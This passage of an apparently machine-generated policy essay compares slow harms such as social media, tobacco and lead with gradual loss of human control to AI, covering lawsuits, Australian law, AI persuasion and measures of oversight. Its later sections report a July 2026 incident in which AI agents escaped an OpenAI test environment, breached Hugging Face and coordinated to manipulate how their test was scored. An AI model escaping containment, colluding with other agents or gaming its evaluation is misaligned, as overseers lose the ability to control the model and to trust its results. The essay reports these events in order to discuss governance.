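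In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents over the same period. They compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should be similar except that the law covers only the younger group. If the law had an effect, use would change sharply at age 16, and they found no reliable sign that it did. But the study was too small to detect anything less than a very large effect, such as daily use falling by half. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The law may therefore have had a moderate effect that the main test missed.

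Three months is also a short time to change a habit, as Louise Holly of the University of Geneva told Internazionale (*I divieti contro i social media funzionano?*, 2026). eSafety found that the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent. If that share keeps falling, leaving will become easier, because much of what makes it hard is that friends stay.

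Weak enforcement also makes it harder to learn whether the law helps. Suppose that losing an account improves a child's well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for adults:

average improvement = 0.103 (fall in account holding) × 0.06 = 0.006 standard deviations

A study comparing two groups of 2,000 children could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 standard deviations or more, so it would probably find no effect from a law that hardly changed how children used social media. Critics could then say that the law had failed, and platforms could say that their products were harmless, although the study would not have shown what happens when children use them much less.

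Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, have asked Australia's High Court to strike down the country's social media ban for children, arguing that it restricts political communication. Associated Press' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* reports that the hearing ended on 4 November 2026 without a ruling. Britain plans to follow Australia with similar limits, but France's top court blocked a ban for under-15s, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*.

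A second Australian law may do more to improve measurement. In November 2026 Parliament passed a "duty of care" for online services, including AI chatbots, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026) reports that companies must write annual risk assessments, identify potentially addictive features, and give the assessments to the regulator within 30 days if asked. The regulator may also use anonymous accounts to investigate, which the industry group DIGI criticises on privacy grounds in *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recommend similar rules for AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating may not get it, because companies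 choose what to disclose and pay for much of the research.

### The trials of 2026

American law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Lawyers for young people therefore sued over the platforms' design, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube said it would appeal too.

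A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harm to children. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) puts the combined penalty there at $942 million. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state and territory a total of up to $18 billion, roughly one month of its revenue, without admitting wrongdoing. It will also set time limits for teenagers, hide like counts and disable some filters, according to The Pulse of NH's *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles*.

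Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. That condition addresses the risk that a company limiting teenagers' use on its own will lose them to its rivals. Snap settled the second Los Angeles case in November, before its chief executive could testify, and the next test trials are due in March 2027.

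These results provide little evidence in the dispute over cause. Even if the correlation of 0.2 were entirely causal, the doubled risk would imply only about a 52 per cent probability that heavy use had made a given girl unwell. With a correlation of 0.06, the probability would be below 20 per cent. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in one woman's illness, and could consider her history. Another jury could reasonably decide differently about someone else.

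### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have brought similar claims against the makers of AI chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help.

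These plaintiffs have evidence that KGM lacked, a saved conversation that records exactly what the chatbot told the user. But nobody can tell from it what the user would have done without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000, some 70,000 of every 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers would need to know whether the rate among users is higher or lower than it would be without chatbots, and OpenAI holds most of the data for that.

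### Social media and tobacco compared

The American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, on thin evidence. Taking that as the early warning gives this comparison:

| Step | Cigarettes, United States | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1950 | 2011 |
| Official finding of cause | 1964, after 14 years | None after 15 years |
| First major restriction | 1970, after 20 years | 2025 in Australia, after 14 years |
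| First jury award over a user's illness | 1988, after 38 years (later overturned) | 2026, after 15 years (under appeal) |
| Settlement with most US states | 1998, after 48 years | 2026, after 15 years |

Starting from the better-known warnings of 2017 would shorten every interval for social media by six years. The comparison with cigarettes is loose because Australian and American laws differ, but the order of events was very different. Legislators and juries acted on cigarettes after officials had accepted that smoking caused disease, but they acted on social media before officials had accepted that it caused harm. Lawyers already had the tobacco cases as a model, and parents could watch their children use social media.

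Social media companies' control over what users see did not prevent a scandal, thousands of lawsuits or a national law, and users shared criticism of the platforms on the platforms. The weakness is in measuring harm and establishing its cause, where the companies' control of the data has done more damage than any known suppression of news. If social media turns out to do little harm to most teenagers, Australia's law will be a false positive, and researchers may be unable to show it.

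Teenage depression is also an easy test of the argument about information channels, because families and doctors could notice it without using social media. A gradual change in what adults believe, or in how carefully they check it, would not lead anyone to see a doctor, and there is no good survey baseline from before the platforms arrived.

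## What the record suggests about gradual loss of control to AI

A gradual loss of control to AI could be very hard to notice, because incomes and public services might improve while it happened. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and it cannot mistreat them too badly while its soldiers and police can refuse orders.

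Governments that live on oil money instead of taxes, known as rentier states, tend to answer less to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Suppose that a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing people's work, and a strike stops half of that work:

lost revenue = share of revenue from work × share of work that stops

- people do most of the work: 80% × 50% = 40%
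- AI does most of the work: 10% × 50% = 5%

A government that depends on its people would have to negotiate if they went on strike, but one that no longer depends on them could probably ignore the strike. The second government could share the profits from AI with everyone, but it still wouldn't depend on its people, and they would then depend on it for their income.

If this is right, AI would weaken the people who normally correct a harm. Lead may have lowered some future regulators' IQs by a few points, but the government still needed voters, and scientists outside the industry could still measure the lead. Asbestos did not change how juries reached verdicts. AI, however, could take over part of the work of inspectors, statisticians, journalists and judges, and people who rely on the same few AI systems may all miss the same problem.

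Some investigators already depend on AI. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it had to switch to an open model that it could adapt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also used AI agents to go through the records. As long as somebody can check the results another way, using AI in an investigation is no more a loss of control than using a computer.

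### Objections to the argument

Sceptics complain that nobody has specified the steps from widespread AI to people losing control. They argue that AI that gives good advice and accurate forecasts could help people govern better, and that inequality could grow without humanity as a whole losing its influence. If a particular factor decides the outcome, researchers should be able to name and track it. The criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues explain the incentives in detail but don't say at what point the loss of influence would become critical.

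The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew, though others, such as Michael Ross, have found that oil helps autocrats stay in power. Strong institutions may therefore survive when the government needs taxpayers less. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so its history cannot show what would happen if AI replaced them too.

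The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions will have time to adapt, because companies have to reorganise before a new technology changes much. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity. Figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026 support them on adoption, since the share of American firms using AI had risen only from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people's jobs to shift toward supervising AI, but a supervisor who approves whatever the system recommends has little control.

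### Looking for an equivalent of blood lead

Blood lead was a good measure because a government laboratory could test a sample of the whole population in the same way year after year. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of human influence, including the first four in this table, but none works as well.

| Indicator | Who could supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Statistical agencies, which already publish it | It stays the same if people earn their wages by approving AI decisions |
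| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Companies | Nobody has agreed what counts as making a decision |
| Share of widely read material that AI produces | Platforms and researchers | AI text is hard to identify reliably |
| Complexity of new laws | Anyone with access to the archives | Laws can become more complex for other reasons |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | AI companies | The companies measure themselves |

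Workers' share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a large fall would be easy to notice. But it would probably come after companies had already handed many decisions to AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier, although people still supervise this work. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. An outside body would need to rate a sample of the same projects before anyone could rely on the trend. Even an accurate figure would reveal little about typical AI use, because Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of AI in the world. Similarly, blood tests of workers at a lead additive plant would reveal little about the average driver's exposure to lead.

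A more direct measure would test whether people still catch an AI system's mistakes. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 AI recommendations on benefit claims and approves 990. The system may be excellent, or the official may have stopped reading. If the agency secretly adds 50 recommendations with serious errors and the official rejects only 10 of them, her review catches about 20 per cent of such errors. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If a government ran the test in the same offices every year, the results could reveal a decline in how many errors people catch.

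The baseline is a more urgent problem, because a government can start counting late but cannot go back and measure life before AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack outside reference points for judging how well many institutions serve people. Comparing users of AI with non-users would repeat Robert Kehoe's error with lead, because non-users are also exposed to AI through the news they read and the decisions officials make about them. Archives preserve the laws and court opinions of earlier decades, but they rarely show how carefully anyone checked them. An agency could create a partial baseline by having people decide a random sample of cases without AI, as long as it still employs people who know how.

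### Persuasion

A harm that changes how people think can weaken the public pressure needed to correct it, and AI is now very good at changing minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI had persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people who say they have changed their minds may not act on it.

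An experiment of this kind does not show what happens over years, or when several AI systems argue for opposite sides. Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent for at least two months. But Hackenburg and others found in a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that wanted to play down a harm could therefore do far more with AI than cigarette makers could with a newspaper advertisement. There is no good evidence yet that AI persuasion has stopped a harm from being corrected.

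### The speed of AI progress

METR estimates how long a task an AI model can complete half the time, counting the hours that a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. Even the two years that officials took to accept the danger of CFCs, the shortest recognition lag among the slow harms, would be a long time at that rate:

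- doublings in two years = 24 months ÷ 4 = 6
- growth in task length = 2⁶ = 64 times

If AI models could do 16-hour tasks at the time of the first warning, they would be able to do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by the time officials accepted the warning. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the trend could slow. The tasks are mostly in software, so the calculation does not show how fast AI will take over decisions in a ministry or hospital. Adoption across the economy has been much slower, which leaves more time for correction than the test results suggest.

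*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares AI policy with the history of seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but 65 per cent of Americans in a 1984 poll still opposed laws that would make people wear them. Bommasani and colleagues think society has a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. They also point out that drivers could protect themselves by wearing a belt, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

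### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in was a focusing event, which slow harms lack. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to manipulate how their test was scored. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that some of the activity was missing from the records. Hugging Face found that the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

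| 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training; OpenAI and METR publish reports on the attack |
| September | The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigate; OpenAI pauses more work after another escape; six companies sign a White House accord |
| October | President Trump sets up a federal task force, which must report within 120 days |
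| November | California sues OpenAI |
| December | The companies set dates for carrying out the accord |

Senator Josh Hawley opened the Senate investigation, as Solender and Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. In the September escape, OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes that an agent had left its test environment, but the training run continued for two more hours. No court has tested these claims.

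With its pauses, OpenAI responded faster than most producers of harmful products have. It also shelved the public release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. But a company can end a voluntary pause when it likes, as Ethyl did when it resumed sales of leaded gasoline in 1926.

The White House accord is voluntary too. The signatories promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to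 Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. With these deadlines, outsiders can at least see whether the companies do what they agreed to do.

Hardly any of this deals with gradual loss of control. The controls listed in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) concern hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems they should not enter. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". A harm spread over years and millions of people would not meet that definition, however large it became.

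The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires people to be able to oversee and override AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring or credit. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until at least December 2027. The law can make a company provide a way to override the system, but without something like the planted-error test, regulators will not know whether anyone uses it well.

The political attention could still lead to broader measures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to suggest policies for AI. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from why an old policy would not work for AI. One of the reviewed works describes how, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider handing dangerous nuclear work to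 an international body. That plan failed, mainly because of the Cold War. The July break-in similarly gives campaigners a chance to propose ways to measure gradual loss of control, although it is poor evidence that such a loss is happening.

### Scientific assessments of AI

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around 100 experts contributed to each of its full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. The experts control the text, as they do in the ozone assessments but not in the UN climate panel's summaries. Yearly editions also suit AI better than the climate panel's six- or seven-year cycle.

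The 2025 edition distinguished an "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine people, from a "passive" one, in which people stop overseeing systems they trust or cannot follow. It focused on the active kind. The 2026 edition added a discussion of human autonomy, including early evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's own skills. Neither edition found that societies are losing control, so warnings of gradual loss of control have not yet gained official acceptance.

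In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel must publish a yearly summary that informs policy without recommending any. It could give countries outside the main AI powers a shared source of evidence. But neither body advises a treaty that governments can tighten. The ozone panels did, and that was a large part of why they worked after 1987.

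An assessment could still narrow the dispute, as the 1985 ozone assessment did. An equivalent finding for AI might be that officials who use a system for several years get worse at catching its errors. Researchers could test that without settling whether humanity will eventually lose control.

### How much evidence should regulators wait for?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily, and proposed research on how much risk AI adds to existing dangers. Casper and colleagues replied that such a standard can keep the evidence from ever appearing. They separate two kinds of rule:

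- **Substantive rules** limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use.
- **Process rules** govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model or report its risks.

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule will produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including reports on how people use a system after its release. In February 2025, they found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted most of them at least in part.

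They also object that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not list. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument closely, but not to reject it. Lawmakers face the same difficulty. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

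The two sides are closer than they appear. The 2024 article also supported incident reporting and a registry of models, but didn't say what regulators should do. A year later, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside harms that have already occurred. It recommends disclosure, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. The report also uses tobacco and energy companies as examples of what happens when a company controls the evidence about its own product.

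They add that AI companies need not follow the same course, since many have called for transparency and published safety plans. OpenAI's response to the break-in partly supports this. It published an account within about six weeks, while cigarette makers hid what they knew for decades. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Good intentions are therefore a weak protection when a company could lose business by acting on them.

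Casper and colleagues have the better argument about process rules, but they make these rules sound too easy by describing the main drawback as some unnecessary paperwork. Reporting can also fail completely, as it did when the DEA mislaid reports of suspicious opioid orders. A disclosure rule needs people with the time and skill to read what companies send.

### Which proposals match which step

| Proposal | Historical counterpart | Step it supports |
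|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Insiders who exposed tobacco companies' files | Warning |
| Disclosure of how people use AI | Surveys of blood lead | Measurement |
| Incident reporting | Britain's yellow cards for drug reactions | Warning and measurement |
| Independent audits | Publicly funded research on lead | Attribution and official acceptance |
| Licensing | Approval of drugs before sale | Binding measure |

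Incident reporting is the most familiar of these proposals, but it would probably reveal the least about a gradual loss of control. Doctors at first missed practolol's eye damage, and an official who slowly stops questioning an AI system has no incident to report. Disclosure would help more if companies had to publish, in a standard form, how many decisions their customers delegate to AI and how often people overrule it. Auditors could then check those figures against a sample of real cases. The auditors in the White House accord have the narrower job of checking the companies' safety controls.

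Licensing has a different limit, because it assesses models one at a time. A regulator can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but every model could pass and people could still lose influence because thousands of organisations had each handed a few decisions to AI. Drug trials miss antibiotic resistance for the same reason. A licence that expired after two years would let the regulator look at actual use before renewing it. By then many customers would have reorganised their work around the system, so the regulator would need to set the renewal conditions before the first sale.
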